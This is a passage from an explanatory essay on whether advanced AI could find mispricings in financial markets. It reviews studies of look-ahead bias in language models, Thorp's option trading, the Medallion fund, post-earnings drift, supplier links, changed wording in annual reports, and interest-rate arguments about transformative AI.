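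Esakia and Goltz then removed the smallest companies and any predictor that was not yet publicly known. With 94 predictors, the neural networks' advantage shrank to about 0.40% a month and was only marginally significant. With six, it was too small to distinguish from chance. The advantage of having more predictors held up better and was still about 0.70% a month after trading costs, so in these tests adding information helped more than using a more sophisticated method to combine it.

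One of their findings casts some doubt on the AI analyst's gains. Using company size as a predictor added 0.48% a month in the conventional test, but it made results worse once they excluded the smallest companies. The AI analyst also relied heavily on size and trading volume. It was restricted to shares similar to those the funds already held, which should have ruled out most tiny companies, but some of its gains may still have come from shares that a large fund would have struggled to trade.

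### Models that have read about the future

In an ordinary program, a single coding mistake can cause look-ahead bias. A 2023 study in the *Journal of Financial Economics* reported that machine learning could pick mutual funds with an alpha of 2.4% a year after all costs. Swedroe's *Machine Learning Can't Pick Winning Funds* reports that researchers who repeated the work two years later found a coding error that had given the algorithms access to future information. According to the investment adviser IFA, correcting the error cut the best algorithm's alpha by 1.42 percentage points a year, and the remainder was no longer statistically significant. The error came to light because the original researchers had published their code.

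Language models are harder to test on earlier markets, because the text that gives them their skill also describes what happened later. For example, text up to 2024 includes many accounts of how Nvidia's shares soared in 2023. If a researcher gives a model trained on that text the news from January 2023 and asks whether to buy Nvidia, it may recommend the shares because the result was in its training data. Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't reliably fix this, since that information can affect its answer without appearing in the reasons it gives.

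Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, show how much such models can remember. They asked three leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, 2,000 questions about prices, trends and events between January 2022 and June 2023. Average scores ranged from 85% on individual prices to 93% on how shares had reacted to events. In another test, they altered the news and prices given to five AI trading systems built on GPT-4o. Between 69% and 82% of the systems' predictions stayed the same, which suggests the systems relied heavily on memory.

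The same five systems earned total returns 50–72% lower in the second half of 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended, than in the middle of 2021, although the market rose by about 13% in both periods. The questions and the altered inputs are better evidence of memory than this drop is. An annual Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, so large differences between two half-years are common even without any memory of the future.

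The cleanest solution is to train a model only on text from before the test date. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, built a pair of such models for every year from 1999 to 2024. Text from before 2000 was so scarce that they trained one of the first two models on the same text more than 70 times. They then used the models to forecast the next day's share returns from news, over the period 2008 to 2023. The models did about as well as Llama 3.1, a larger model whose training text was not restricted by date, so the researchers concluded that look-ahead bias was modest in this task.

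Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, estimated the bias more directly. They trained twelve models from scratch, each on text up to a different year from 2013 to 2024. Each model read the following year's headlines and judged whether they were good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. The researchers then tested a portfolio of shares bought on good news and sold short on bad news. They repeated the test with the 2024 model reading every year's headlines, and did the same with a larger series of date-limited models from *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026).

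Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison over a longer period in *The Inefficient Pricing of News*. They used a language model to turn 6.7 million Reuters articles from 1996 to 2022 into lists of numbers, removed the part that was predictable from known facts about the companies, and used the rest to choose shares each month. Their main model was Mistral, which has seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). To check for look-ahead bias, they repeated the work with the smaller models of He and colleagues. Powell (2026) reports the results of that check in *The 'biggest market anomaly ever found'*.

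| Model | Sharpe ratio with earlier text only | Sharpe ratio with later text as well |
|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| Point-in-time model, 4 billion parameters | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| Model of He and colleagues, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.63 | 1.61 |

The strategies differ, so figures can be compared only within a row. In all three cases, most or all of the performance remains when the model has no knowledge of the future. Yan and colleagues still found a statistically significant bias. When the 2024 model rated a company more favourably than the date-limited model did, the company's shares tended to do better the next day, by 0.26% for a typical difference between the two ratings.

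With Mistral, the news strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 3.1, almost twice that of the smaller model. Powell reports that the researchers attribute the difference to the smaller model's weaker grasp of language. If so, a model that understood the same articles better would have earned far more, as people who expect large profits from a superhuman predictor would hope. But Mistral may also have memorized more about the companies. The check showed that hindsight did not help a small model, and a larger one can store many more facts. Testing a date-limited model as capable as Mistral would show whether memorization explains the difference. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* reports that date-limited models with four billion parameters are already approaching older unrestricted models in common-sense reasoning and language comprehension.

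The result is also much weaker among the larger companies that a large investor would want to trade. Mistral's Sharpe ratio was 1.4 among companies above the median size on the New York Stock Exchange. The strategy replaced about 75% of its holdings every month, and Didisheim and colleagues assumed that trading cost 0.10% of the amount traded. That cost estimate came from the trades of Kelly's firm, AQR, between 1998 and 2011. Trading would have cost considerably more in 1996, when shares were still priced in eighths of a dollar.

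These models could convert 6.7 million articles into consistent numerical forecasts for about 4,000 companies, and learn from millions of past examples how prices had responded. No investor could have done this with software in 1996. But none of the models reads a single article better than a good financial journalist, and a dozen people could have kept up with the reading, since 6.7 million articles over 27 years is about 680 a day. So the tests show what a model with below-human understanding could find by processing every article consistently, when no competitor was doing the same. They don't show how much more a model with deeper understanding would have found.

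### Thorp's early option formula

A few investors have traded real money with better methods than other traders had, so their experience can show how real markets respond, which simulations cannot. One of them, the mathematician Edward Thorp, began trading warrants in the 1960s. A warrant gives its owner the right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price. By his own account, in 1967 Thorp arrived at essentially the formula for valuing options that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973, and he used it to trade in the years between.

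Suppose a warrant sells for $5, but the formula values it at $4 and implies that its price will move by about 50 cents for each $1 move in the share. The trader can sell two warrants short and buy one share, so that when the share price moves a little, the gain on one side offsets the loss on the other. By adjusting the number of shares as prices move, the trader can expect to collect roughly the $1 overpricing on each warrant without forecasting the share price.

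Thorp's fund, later called Princeton Newport Partners, returned about 15% a year after fees from late 1969 to the end of 1988, compared with about 10% for the S&P 500. It had no losing year. The formula was public for most of that time, so these returns cannot measure the value of having it early. Thorp also traded convertible bonds and other securities that needed similar calculations.

Thorp's edge did come mainly from intelligence. The share prices, interest rates and terms of the warrants were available to everybody, and a hedge that took days to set up did not depend on speed. Thorp's rivals lacked a good way to calculate what the warrants were worth. But he was only slightly ahead of other people, since two economists reached the same result within a few years. The options market was also small before the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in 1973, so even a correct formula could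 not have made anyone enormously rich in the 1960s.

Traders bought and sold options for centuries without the Black–Scholes formula, which later came to seem basic. Their failure to make easy profits was weak evidence of what a better theory could find. The advantage from such a theory can also spread quickly. Texas Instruments was soon advertising a calculator that could work out Black–Scholes values.

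### The Medallion fund

The Medallion fund is the strongest known case of a lasting advantage in ordinary markets. The mathematician Jim Simons founded Renaissance Technologies, which runs the fund, and hired mainly scientists instead of experienced investors. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman puts the fund's average return from 1988 to 2018 at 66% a year before fees. It made more than $100 billion in trading profits over that period.

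Zuckerman describes several sources of this advantage. Renaissance collected and cleaned detailed price records before most other firms thought them worth having, and its staff searched them for patterns using methods from speech recognition and code-breaking. Fast automated trading and careful control of costs let it profit from patterns too weak for most investors, and borrowing multiplied the gains. Secrecy also kept rivals from copying it. We therefore can't tell how much of the return came from intelligence alone.

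The forecasts did not have to be very accurate. Robert Mercer, who later helped lead the firm, said the firm was right on about 50.75% of its trades. If all bets were independent and the same size, with equal gains and losses, a trader with that record would need about 18,000 bets a year to reach a Sharpe ratio of 2, while one who was right 52% of the time would need only 2,500. The most successful fund on record may therefore have been only slightly better than chance on each trade, so we shouldn't assume its results are close to the limit of what anyone could predict.

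Medallion's size is the best evidence for a limit on profits. Renaissance has kept it to around $10 billion by paying out gains, and since 2005 has run it almost entirely for its own staff and their associates. If $10 billion grew at 66% a year with no payouts, it would reach about $1.6 trillion in ten years. The people who knew the strategy best evidently believed that it would stop working long before then, because larger trades would move prices too far.

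Renaissance's experience with larger sums supports them. Besides Medallion, Renaissance runs funds for outside investors, which hold shares for longer and can accept much more money. In 2020 Medallion reportedly gained 76% while the largest of the outside funds lost about 20%. One year is a short test, but the outside funds have never approached Medallion's long-run record. Renaissance's skill at finding small, brief mispricings has not given it a comparable advantage over longer periods.

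The limit of about $10 billion applies to forecasts as good as Medallion's, and a stronger predictor would have a higher limit. In the simple model of price impact, a predictor that found gaps twice as large in the same shares could buy twice as many shares before its own trades used up the opportunity, and would earn four times as much.

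## Public information that prices absorb slowly

Share prices can take weeks or months to reflect facts that anyone can look up. A trader who understands such a fact early can profit without private information or great speed, so these delays are an obvious opportunity for a superhuman predictor. Researchers have measured several such delays but can only guess how many others exist.

### Why a public fact can stay out of a price

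A fact reaches a price only when somebody reads it, works out what it means for a company's value and trades on it. Reading alone takes a long time. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) puts the average length of American companies' annual reports from 1995 to 2014 at 44,430 words. At 250 words a minute, reading one report takes about three hours, and reading the reports of 4,000 companies takes six years of full-time work. Just after the average report appears, investors download it from the regulator's website only about 28 times, although some read it through other services.

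Connecting facts is harder still. A group of 4,000 companies contains about eight million pairs, and news about one company in a pair might matter to the other. Nobody can keep all these links in mind, so an analyst who follows sports retailers may never think about the firms that supply them.

### Drift after earnings announcements

When a company announces better profits than investors expected, its share price tends to jump at once and then keep rising for weeks. After disappointing profits, it tends to keep falling. Economists call this post-earnings-announcement drift, and Ray Ball and Philip Brown first documented it in 1968.

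In a 1989 test, Victor Bernard and Jacob Thomas ranked companies by earnings surprise, the gap between actual and expected earnings, scaled to allow comparison between companies. Stocks in the top tenth then returned more than those in the bottom tenth in 41 of 48 quarters, according to *Post–earnings-announcement drift*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki. If each quarter were a coin flip, the chance of 41 or more wins would be about one in three million. This drift in returns lasted up to 60 days, according to CFA Institute (2025).

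The drift has since faded. Freeport Logbook's *Post-Earnings-Announcement Drift* puts the gap between the best and worst groups at about 5% in the 1980s and 1990s and 3% or less by the late 2010s. *Rest in Peace Post-Earnings Announcement Drift* (Martineau, 2022) finds no drift in large stocks since 2006 and that it has recently disappeared even in microcaps, the smallest listed companies. Even before then, most of the drift was in shares that were hard to trade. *Liquidity and the Post-Earnings-Announcement Drift* (Chordia, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) found that a strategy based on earnings surprises earned 2.43% a month in the least liquid stocks and 0.04% in the most liquid.

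Two papers accepted for publication in 2025 disputed this and reported that the drift persisted. UCLA Anderson Review's *Is Post-Earnings Announcement Drift a Thing?* describes a reply by the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, who rebuilt one paper's earnings strategy with data from 2001 to 2024. The strategy's t-statistic was 2.18 with all stocks included, but fell to 1.43 without microcaps, which make up about 3% of the market's value. Some drift may still exist in larger companies, but 24 years of data are not enough to distinguish it from luck.

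### From a customer's bad news to its supplier's price

Earnings surprises are easy to find, and many traders look for them. Cohen and Frazzini (2008), in *Economic Links and Predictable Returns*, studied cases where investors had to work out what news about one company meant for another. Their main example is Coastcast, a maker of golf club heads that depended on Callaway Golf for half its sales in 2001.

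On June 8, 2001, before the market opened, Callaway cut its forecast of quarterly revenue from $300 million to $250 million. Its expected earnings fell from 70 cents a share to about 36. By the end of the day, its shares were 30% below their price two days earlier. Coastcast's share price did not react. Analysts still expected it to earn $2 a share for the year, and all of them recommended buying it. Cohen and Frazzini found no mention of Coastcast in newswires or financial publications in the two months after Callaway's announcement. On July 19 Coastcast reported a loss of 4 cents a share, and its price finally fell. A trader who sold Coastcast short on Callaway's news would have made 20% in two months.

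Callaway accounted for half of Coastcast's sales. If Callaway reduced its orders in line with its revenue, by a sixth, Coastcast would lose a twelfth of its sales, and its profits would probably fall by more because many of its costs were fixed. Callaway's lower revenue and its share of Coastcast's sales were both public, but apparently few investors connected the two.

Researchers can always find one striking case in hindsight, so Cohen and Frazzini also tested the idea on the whole market. American companies must name any customer that provides more than 10% of their sales. Cohen and Frazzini used these disclosures to identify 11,484 supplier–customer relationships between 1980 and 2004. Each month they bought the 20% of suppliers whose customers' shares had done best in the previous month, and sold short the 20% whose customers' shares had done worst. This strategy earned 1.55% a month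 after adjusting for common risks.

On average, a supplier's price made about 60% of its eventual move in the month the customer's price moved and the other 40% over the next six months. Small suppliers' prices made 35% of their move in the first month, compared with 69% for larger suppliers. The customers' own prices made 94% of their move in the first month. Investors therefore understood the news quickly but were slow to apply it to the supplier.

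Limited attention explains the delay well. The delay was less severe when many of the supplier's mutual fund owners also owned its customer. Managers who held both tended to trade the supplier's shares when news about the customer came out, while those who held only the supplier traded about three months later.

Trading costs would have taken much of the profit. A customer's return in one month poorly predicts its return in the next, so the strategy would have replaced about four-fifths of its holdings every month. At the dealers' minimum margin on a $20 share before 1997, that trading would have cost about 1% a month. A trader could have reduced the cost by holding each position for several months, since the drift lasted that long.

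### Changed wording in annual reports

*Lazy Prices* studies how slowly prices respond to changes in a company's own reports. Companies usually copy most of last year's report into this year's. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen suspected that the changes contain news, and that investors miss them because they don't compare the two texts. Financial tables show last year's figures beside this year's, but the text doesn't show last year's wording.

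They measured the similarity of successive reports in four ways. One of them, the Jaccard measure, is the number of different words that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

"We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five of their six distinct words, so J is 0.83. "We expect weakness in sales" and the first sentence share only two of their eight distinct words, so J is 0.25. The measure ignores meaning, so it does not show whether a change is good or bad news.

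Between 1995 and 2014, a portfolio that bought the companies whose reports had changed least and sold short those whose reports had changed most earned 0.34–0.58% a month, depending on how change was measured. A portfolio based on changes to the section on risks earned 1.88% a month, but this was the highest of several results and had a t-statistic of only 2.76, so luck may have inflated it. Measuring the amount of change without interpreting the text worked because 86% of the changes were negative.

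Cohen and colleagues give the example of Baxter, a medical company. Its report of February 23, 2010 warned of "substantial additional charges" over its Colleague infusion pumps. The previous year's report had mentioned only additional charges. The 2010 report also mentioned recalls 50% more often. The share price did not move. In late April and early May, the *New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening the rules for such pumps and that Baxter was recalling its own, and the shares fell more than 20% in about two weeks.

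The whole sample shows the same pattern. Prices barely react on the day of filing, and the returns continue for up to 18 months without reversing. The effect is weaker when many investors have downloaded both years' reports, which suggests that readers who compared them noticed the changes.

The profit was also not confined to small companies that are hard to trade. The average company that the strategy sold short was worth $3.5 billion, more than the average company it bought, and its shares were fairly cheap to borrow. The strategy also rarely traded.

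### How many more such facts are there?

Each of these studies tested a link that a researcher had thought of. People who expect large gains from a superhuman predictor think the published links are a small sample of those that exist. Any of the eight million pairs of companies might share a supplier, a regulator or a technology, and few of those links appear in a database.

Sceptics reply that the known patterns were modest, often costly to trade, and faded once people knew about them. The best figures on this fading come from a 2016 study by McLean and Pontiff, who found that returns from the patterns were 58% lower after publication. Luck in the original results could explain up to 26 points of that fall, and they attribute the other 32 to traders who learned of the patterns from the research. The decline was larger for patterns with higher original returns, and the remaining profits were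 greater in shares that were risky or hard to trade.

If the customer strategy lost 58% of its original return, it would now earn about 0.65% a month before costs. It was probably weakening before publication, since its average monthly return fell from 1.96% in 1981–1992 to 1.27% in 1993–2004.

The decline after publication is also evidence that prices can be slow to absorb public information. If professional traders had already been using these patterns fully, they would have learned nothing from the research and the returns would not have fallen. So for years, investors with strong incentives to find profitable patterns in public data missed some that academics could find. Most of these patterns were probably not beyond human understanding, since people eventually discovered them.

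More recent work on news suggests that researchers had not yet found the strongest patterns. Didisheim and colleagues compared their news strategy with 132 known patterns in share returns. The strongest known pattern had a Sharpe ratio of 1.4, less than half that of the news strategy. Even among larger companies, the news strategy had a ratio of 1.4, against 0.9 for the strongest known pattern. The news helped to forecast returns up to 18 months ahead, and the strategy's profits showed no sign of fading by the end of 2022.

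This evidence doesn't show how much remains undiscovered. Researchers probably find the strong, simple links first, so the remaining ones are probably weaker on average. But many weak patterns can be valuable together. The customer strategy's results imply an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.8 before costs, and 25 strategies of that quality with uncorrelated returns would have a combined ratio of about 4. It is hard, however, to tell real patterns from lucky ones. CFA Institute warned in a 2026 report that AI can easily test vast numbers of relationships and so produce many false discoveries. When several models trade on the same false pattern, their trades can move prices enough to make it seem real for a while.

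### Have language models shortened the delays?

Language models have made reading much less work, so the delays should be getting shorter. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023, revised 2025), Lopez-Lira and Tang had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate headlines about 4,123 American companies as good, bad or neutral for the share price. All the headlines were published after the model's training data ended. A portfolio based on the ratings would have gained in the market's first reaction on about 90% of days, though nobody could have traded early enough to capture that gain. Prices then tended to drift further in the same direction for a day or two.

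Buying shares on good news and shorting them on bad news earned 0.34% a day from this drift before trading costs. If the strategy replaces all its holdings every day, it must buy and then sell one set of shares, and short and then buy back another. A cost of 0.085% on each of these four trades would eliminate the profit. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as professional dealers, could exploit the drift.

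The strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. The paper suggests that investors' growing use of language models contributed to this fall. But OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022, so its use can't explain the fall between 2021 and 2022. The first and last ratios are also imprecise, with standard errors of about 2 and 1.5, because they cover such short periods.

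ChatGPT's outages provide a better test because their causes are unrelated to any company's news. Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025) quotes a study by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, who found that during outages individual trades moved prices less and returns varied less. They interpret this as a sign that well-informed investors traded less. They also found that AI-assisted trading makes share prices more informative in the long run.

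Another study of outages, *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*, found signs that prices absorb information more slowly when ChatGPT is unavailable. It also found that prices became more efficient after ChatGPT's launch, especially for companies most exposed to its use. But the improvement peaked about 10.5 months after the launch, in the autumn of 2023, and then shrank. The study's explanation is that people who rely on similar models make similar mistakes, and these mistakes push prices in the same direction.

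Disagreement among language models can also slow price adjustment. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) gave headlines to six leading models and found systematic differences in how they reasoned about causes. Where the models disagreed more, small companies' prices drifted more after earnings announcements, and large companies' prices were slower to react at first. Language models seem to have shortened some delays, but the evidence doesn't show that they have removed them.

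### Reading faster and understanding more

Traders with machines can match one another's speed, and they already do when trading on earnings announcements. Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev studied 50 heavily traded American stocks from 2008 to 2020 in *Warp Speed Price Moves* (2024). They tested a strategy of buying after good earnings surprises and selling short after bad ones, then closing the position the same evening. In 2008–2015, a trader who waited ten seconds still made an average of 0.80% per trade. In 2016–2020, even an immediate trade earned no significant profit after paying the gap between the buying and selling prices. A superhuman predictor that only read earnings figures faster would gain little from these stocks.

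The *Lazy Prices* strategy is also easy to copy now, because ordinary software can compare two reports. The valuable step was thinking to compare them. A program with a list of major customers can react to news about Callaway by trading Coastcast's stock within a fraction of a second. A strategy based on a link between companies that no list contains is harder to copy, because someone must first discover the link and work out how much it matters.

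Lopez-Lira and Tang found little drift in prices after earnings reports, partnership announcements and clinical trial results. Prices were slower to absorb news of company insiders' share dealings and of presentations at specialized conferences. Understanding still seems scarce for these kinds of news, which readers have to combine with other knowledge. GPT-4's advantage over the weaker GPT-3.5 in predicting the drift was greatest for healthcare conferences, at 0.20 percentage points.

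This test can find only the delays that GPT-4 can recognize. Suppose both GPT-4 and investors missed a flaw in a trial report. The price would not drift towards GPT-4's rating, so the market would seem efficient, but a stronger reader who saw the flaw could still profit. The quick reaction to clinical trials therefore shows only that the market was efficient relative to GPT-4.

Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, provide more direct evidence that putting scattered facts together is valuable. They used twelve OpenAI models from 2021 to 2025 as summaries of the public record up to the date each model's training data ended. They scored the outlook for about 7,000 American shares with each model. Shares with higher scores had higher returns over one month, and the scores generally predicted returns better over longer periods.

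The effect was stronger in companies that many analysts followed, so investors had probably not overlooked them. Lehner and Lopez-Lira think prices absorb the information slowly because combining it from many documents takes a lot of work. However, twelve models provide only twelve starting dates, and shares tend to move together, so thousands of companies provide less evidence than they would if their shares moved independently.

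Even when everyone can buy the same strong model, users still have to judge when to trust it. Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, found that the quality of GPT's numerical reasoning about company earnings varied greatly with context. They argue that equal access to a model does not give users equal results, because the difficulty shifts to evaluating its answers. If one owner kept a much stronger model private, rivals could see prices move but would not necessarily learn why, and they could not reproduce the model's reasoning by buying faster computers.

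So far, investors seem to be using AI mainly to learn more about the near future. Huang and You (2026) find that mutual funds that adopt AI gather more information about companies' short-term prospects and less about their long-term ones. Share prices then become better guides to near-term earnings but worse ones to long-term fundamentals, so a forecaster who can look further ahead has more to gain.

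## Mispricings that take years to correct

The evidence for market efficiency is weakest for forecasts that look years ahead. Researchers can check how fast prices react to thousands of headlines in a single year, but if they suspect that a whole industry has been underpriced for a decade, they get only about one observation every ten years. Large mispricings could therefore last for years without anyone being able to prove they exist, though a trader who found one might also wait years for the profit.

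### Why long-horizon tests are weak

Suppose an investor's true alpha is 3% a year and the volatility of the returns is 15%. Over T years, the measured average has a standard error of 15/√T. For an alpha of 3% to equal two standard errors,

T = (2 × 15 / 3)² = 100 years

Even with a century of data, the investor would have only a 50% chance of passing the test, because half of all results fall below the true average by chance. With 30 years of data, the test would miss the alpha more than four times in five. Yet by then the investor would typically have more than twice as much money as someone who had earned only the market's return.

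There are too few separate outcomes to test forecasts over long periods. The 76 years from 1926 to 2001 contain 66 different ten-year spans, but these overlap so much that they provide little more information than seven independent observations. The joint-hypothesis problem, which hardly matters over a few days, also grows with the length of the forecast. If two economists disagree by 1 percentage point a year about the normal reward for risk, the difference compounds to more than 10% over a decade.

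The same arithmetic applies to a superhuman predictor. If it made a single bet with a Sharpe ratio of 0.2, outside investors would need a century of results to distinguish its skill from luck, and the predictor itself would learn little from its mistakes. With 25 independent bets like this, its Sharpe ratio would rise to 1, and four years would be enough. The problem is worst for pricing errors that affect all shares at once, because a trader can't spread money across many independent cases of them.

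### Single shares and the whole market

Paul Samuelson thought that competition among traders removes errors in the price of one share relative to others, but that the market as a whole can still spend long periods above or below its proper value. *One Simple Test of Samuelson's Dictum for the Stock Market* (Jung and Shiller, 2002) quotes a letter in which he wrote that modern markets show "considerable micro efficiency" but also "considerable macro inefficiency".

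Jung and Shiller tested this with a simple formula for the price of a share:

D/P = r − g

Here D/P is the dividend yield (the yearly dividend divided by the price), r is the return investors require, and g is the dividend growth they expect. The average return in the data was 6.4%. If r is 6.4%, a company with a 2% yield should raise its dividends by about 4.4% a year, and one with an 8% yield should cut them by about 1.6%. Each extra point of yield should go with one point less of later growth, a slope of −1.

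Only 49 American companies had complete records from 1926 to 2001. For 42 of them, a higher dividend yield went with lower dividend growth over the next ten years. When Jung and Shiller pooled the companies, the slope of dividend growth on yield was −0.59 over ten years and −0.71 over 25. When they combined the same companies into one portfolio, the slope had the wrong sign, at +0.34 over ten years and +0.70 over 25. Prices therefore helped predict later dividends for individual companies but not for the group as a whole.

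These 49 companies are unusual because they survived so long. Some of the fit also comes from companies in deep trouble. For example, Schlumberger's share price fell so far after the 1929 crash that its dividend yield reached 40%, and the company stopped paying the dividend in 1932. The portfolio result is weaker still, since the data contain only about three separate 25-year periods. The joint-hypothesis problem applies here too, because the test assumes that investors always require the same return.

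Samuelson's dictum can hold even if traders judge the whole market no worse than they judge single companies. Suppose that real differences in companies' prospects make their share prices vary by 40%, and that a mood shared by all investors adds an error of 15%. The error accounts for only 12% of the variance in the price of a single share. In a portfolio of 49 such shares, the differences between companies mostly cancel, so they add a variation of only 40%/√49, or 5.7%. The shared error is still 15%, so it accounts for 87% of the portfolio's variance.

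A superhuman predictor that recognized this error would find it in every share, but buying all of them would still amount to one bet. That bet would also be hard to hedge. A trader who thinks one oil company is too expensive can short it and buy another, but a trader betting on the whole stock market has no comparable market in which to take the opposite position.

### Demand that investors could have seen coming

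Industries offer more separate bets than the whole market does. DellaVigna and Pollet (2007), in *Demographics and Industry Returns*, found a case where the relevant facts were public years in advance. If unusually many children are born in 2004, demand for school buses will rise from 2010. Bus makers will earn more if new competitors can't enter quickly, and an investor who knows the number of births can work this out in 2004. In an efficient market, bus makers' shares should rise that year.

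DellaVigna and Pollet made such forecasts for 48 American industries, from toys and bicycles to nursing homes. They used birth and death rates to predict the number of people of each age, and household surveys to estimate what each age group buys. Each forecast used only information from before the year in question.

Expected demand five to ten years ahead predicted an industry's share returns, but expected demand over the next five years did not, apparently because prices already reflected it. Shares returned an extra 5 to 10 percentage points in the following year for each additional percentage point of yearly growth in the later demand. The effect was strongest for demand about seven years ahead and disappeared beyond eight. DellaVigna and Pollet prefer the explanation that investors pay attention only to the next several years. Analysts' longest earnings forecasts covered five years.

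From 1974 to 2003, a strategy of buying industries with good long-term demand and selling short those with poor demand earned about 6% a year after adjusting for risk. It earned more than 8% in industries dominated by a few companies and almost nothing in the others. This fits the explanation, because in those other industries new competitors can absorb extra demand before it raises profits.

The evidence is much weaker than a 6% return suggests. Thirty years of data gave a t-statistic only a little above 2. From 1939 to 2003, the strategy earned 4% a year, which was not statistically significant, and using all 48 industries instead of the 20 most affected by age reduced the return to 2.7%. DellaVigna and Pollet also cannot rule out that these industries carried some risk their models missed.

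If the result is real, prices left out something that people could have predicted without exceptional intelligence. The children had already been born, so the number who would need school buses was largely predictable. The market would then have been inefficient relative to anyone who looked seven years ahead and calculated the demand.

### Are prices becoming better long-term forecasts?

Share prices seem to have become better predictors of company earnings several years ahead. Bai, Philippon and Savov (2013), in *Have Financial Markets Become More Informative?*, measured how much a company's share price adds to a forecast of its later earnings. They compared companies in the S&P 500 in each year from 1960, controlling for current earnings and type of business.

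Suppose two such companies have the same current earnings, but one's market value relative to its assets is one standard deviation higher. In 1960, the more highly valued company would, on average, earn about 4 cents more per dollar of those assets five years later. By 2010, the difference was about 7 cents. The difference in earnings three years ahead rose from 3 cents to 5, while the difference one year ahead hardly changed.

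Prices in 1960 therefore left out information about future earnings that later prices contained, at least for large companies. Some of this information may not have been available in 1960, but Bai and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to investors' own research. Outside the S&P 500, prices seem to have become less accurate predictors of future earnings, probably because many young, hard-to-value companies joined the market.

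Investors' better knowledge of future earnings did not make returns noticeably harder to predict. In both 1960 and 2010, companies with high valuations tended to earn lower returns afterwards, and Bai and colleagues found no trend in this tendency, which may come from mispricing or from differences in risk.

Funds that adopt AI have turned towards short-term information, which may have begun to reverse the improvement. In *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment*, Huang and You studied American funds from 2010 to 2023 and counted a fund as an AI adopter once it had hired a manager with AI expertise. By 2023 there were 172 adopters, managing about $2.2 trillion. After adoption, their average turnover rose from 60% to 81%, while turnover at similar funds stayed at about 60%. The adopters' trades became better at predicting earnings over the next year but worse at predicting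 earnings two to three years ahead. The same change appeared in shares that the funds had held all along, so it did not come only from buying different companies.

Huang and You give two reasons for this shift. Ten years of quarterly data contain fewer than 30 usable examples for a three-year forecast, and most of those overlap, so a program has little to learn from. Long-term forecasts are also less attractive to trade on, even when accurate, because many unrelated events can move the price before the forecast comes true.

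Only the first reason depends on the technology. Most of the period came before ChatGPT, when funds relied on programs that find statistical patterns in large amounts of data. A predictor that could reason about births, factories and competitors would need fewer past examples, as DellaVigna and Pollet's forecasts show, but it would face the same risks while it waited for prices to correct.

### The argument from low interest rates

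Advanced AI is itself the subject of a long-horizon dispute about market prices. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, long-term interest rates would be far higher. They started from a standard formula:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate (after inflation), ρ is how much people discount the future, including for the chance that they will be dead, g is economic growth, and σ is how strongly people prefer steady consumption. People who expect to be dead or much richer have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more interest. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise the real interest rate from 3% to 31%.

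To allow for uncertainty about the date, Chow and colleagues used forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving in each year until 2030 and a 3–4% chance in each year after that. They assumed its arrival would bring a 15% chance of human extinction and an 85% chance of 30% growth. On these assumptions, the real interest rate on a 30-year loan should be 5.9%, compared with 2.8% with no prospect of such AI. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%.

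Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were making an enormous mistake. They estimated that long-term government bonds would lose about $1 trillion in value if their rates rose by 3 percentage points. No single trader could make all of that by short selling, because selling on such a scale would push rates up.

Critics reply that the bet cannot pay the people who make it. If an asset paid $100 on the day after transformative AI arrived, its owner would by then be dead or so rich that $100 hardly mattered, so nobody would want to hold it on the last day. Nobody would therefore buy it the day before to resell it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. A bet on higher interest rates has a similar flaw, because it pays in time only if many other people change their minds well before AI arrives. Investors who expect AI soon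 could instead spend more and save less, but even the richest of them spend too little to move interest rates. On this view, rates reflect the beliefs of millions of ordinary savers, and better-informed traders have little reason to correct the rates.

Chow and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They wrote that the bet would fail this way only if AI took over almost overnight, before markets noticed. They also pointed out that borrowing to spend now can make sense even if the market never corrects. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction within a year, and can borrow $10 at no interest, expects to repay only $5 on average. That is a reason to borrow, but it would not build lasting wealth. The critics' argument also fails if property still matters after AI arrives. Some investors who expected AI soon thought property would still matter, and bought shares in chipmakers and AI developers.

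Another objection is that AI might push interest rates down, because people who fear losing their jobs to machines have a reason to save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, in whose model AI can raise growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. If the model is right, low rates in 2022 were consistent with investors expecting AI soon.

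### What rates and shares have done since

The response of bonds to AI news has been hard to interpret. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looked at 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when leading companies released new models, and found that yields on long-term American government bonds fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average around those dates. In a simple version of the formula, this means that the releases led investors to expect slower growth, a lower chance of an extreme outcome, or both. Bond yields cannot show which extreme outcome investors had in mind, extinction or limitless wealth, because money loses its value in either case. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reproduced the result but found that yields may not have moved overall across a broader set of releases.

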